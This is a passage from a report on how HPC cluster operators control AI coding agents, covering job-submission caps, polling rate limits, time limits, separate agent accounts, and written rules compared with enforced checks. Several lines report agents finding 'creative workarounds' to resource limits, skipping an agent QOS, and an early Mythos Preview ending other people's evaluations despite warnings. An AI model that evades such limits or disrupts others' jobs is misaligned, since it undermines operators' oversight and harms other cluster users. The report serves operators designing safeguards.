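**Flooding.** Ross (2026), in conference slides about the machines from which users submit jobs, describes the fear that an agent told to "run at scale" will submit 10,000 separate jobs. Harvard's limit of 10,100 jobs would allow all of them. Chicago's default limit of 200 would block the 201st, but an agent that kept retrying would still load the scheduler. The refusal would work better if the error message included instructions to wait or combine jobs.

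A job array with the option `--array=1-200%20` submits 200 trials with one command and lets 20 run at a time. Aalto University provides sample instructions that tell agents to use arrays or group short tasks. An operator who doesn't want to rely on the agent to set that limit can cap each user's running jobs. Zheng and colleagues leave open whether the agent, the harness or the scheduler should enforce such limits.

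A limit on polling the scheduler usually works like a refillable allowance. Suppose each user can make 30 queries at once and regains two every second. A person who types a few commands won't notice the limit. An agent that checks in a tight loop will use up the 30 almost immediately and then be held to two a second. The limit protects the scheduler from the worst bursts but still allows 120 queries a minute, compared with the one or two that NERSC recommends. The agent also uses up its user's allowance, so the user's own commands may slow down.

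Written limits are stricter. Aalto University tells agents to wait at least 15 seconds between status checks. In the earlier example of 200 five-minute trials that finish in 50 minutes, an agent that followed this rule would check at most 200 times, compared with 636 times at the Harvard average. One command can report on all of a user's jobs, so the agent wouldn't lose much by checking less often.

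LUMI's position is less clear because its draft and published guides differ. The draft bans tools that poll Slurm every few seconds, and reports that administrators have temporarily blocked users who overloaded the system until they showed they had fixed their tools. The published guide omits both passages. It warns about aggressive queries, says staff may end disruptive processes, and leaves room for stricter rules. LUMI's announcement makes the guide required reading for everyone who uses an agent there.

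NCAR's `qcmd` submits one command as a batch job and returns only when the job ends, so an agent can wait for it instead of polling. By default, `qcmd` requests 32 cores. NCAR's example uses it for a build that runs four tasks at a time, which would leave most of those cores idle unless the user changed the request.

Zheng and colleagues suggest a service that collects the state of all jobs and sends agents only the changes that matter to them. They note that such notices could leave out context or miss conditions that need constant monitoring. For example, a notice at the end of a 12-hour run comes too late if the training went wrong in the first ten minutes. An agent could catch the problem sooner by occasionally reading the job's log file, which doesn't involve the scheduler.

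A short time limit caps how long a forgotten job can hold idle GPUs. In the earlier example, eight GPUs sat idle from midnight to 8 a.m. while an agent waited for approval. If the allocation had started at midnight with a two-hour limit, Slurm would have released the GPUs at 2 a.m., wasting 16 GPU-hours instead of 64. But the same limit would also kill a useful three-hour training run that didn't save its progress. Cancelling jobs when their GPUs are idle is more selective, but it has the problems described earlier.

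**Separate limits for agents.** An operator could create a QOS for agents with a limit of, say, four GPUs and 50 submitted jobs. Most simply, the operator could ask users to have their agents specify that QOS each time they submit a job. But an agent acts under its user's account, so it could omit the QOS and use the user's ordinary limits.

A separate login account for the agent would close that gap if the operator restricted the account to the agent QOS. The scheduler's records would then show which jobs came from agents, and staff could suspend a misbehaving agent without locking out its user. On a typical cluster, the agent also couldn't cancel jobs its user had submitted by hand. But the user would have to give the new account access to her project files, and she could still start an agent under her own name. Lentner lists separate identities for agents and people as an open question.

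One cluster operator says his site already has some limits specific to agents. In a May post to a mailing list for cluster administrators, *HPC meets agentic AI tools, any advice / thoughts?*, Sayed (2026) wrote that the site keeps a backup copy of critical and clinical data where no agent can reach it, and that it had "implemented spawn limits and cycle timers". These probably cap how many processes an agent can start and how long it can keep looping, but he didn't explain them or report results.

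### Instructions compared with enforcement

Almost every site gives agents written instructions, and several warn users not to rely on them. NERSC recommends its own rules file for Claude Code but warns that the file "does not guarantee correct behavior". CHTC, at the University of Wisconsin, says such files can reduce accidental misuse but can't replace a person's review.

Instructions are still useful for rules that software can't easily check, such as keeping production work off test partitions. Enforcement works better for actions that software can recognize, such as starting a training run on a login node. Ross, however, describes hard limits on processor time, memory and disk space as blunt and painful to tune. These limits apply to every agent and users can't opt out, but he says agents find "creative workarounds" and ordinary users can run into unexpected trouble.

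The cases described earlier give mixed evidence on whether instructions work. In ComputeWise, an instruction to keep GPUs busy changed agents' behavior. But the Dublin researchers needed a script as well as a written ban to keep training off the login node, and warnings didn't stop an early Mythos Preview from ending other people's evaluations.

None of the operators discussed here has published figures on agents' behavior before and after a new rule. USC's tests show that its check gives the intended answers, but they don't show what agents do next in everyday use. After a blocked command, an agent might move the work into a Slurm job, following the instructions in the message, or look for another way to run it on the login node. USC's log records each answer the check gives, so staff could count how often agents are blocked and see whether that number falls over time. They could also track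 how often users refuse a job submission. If users approved nearly every script within a second or two, the approval step would probably do little to protect the queue.
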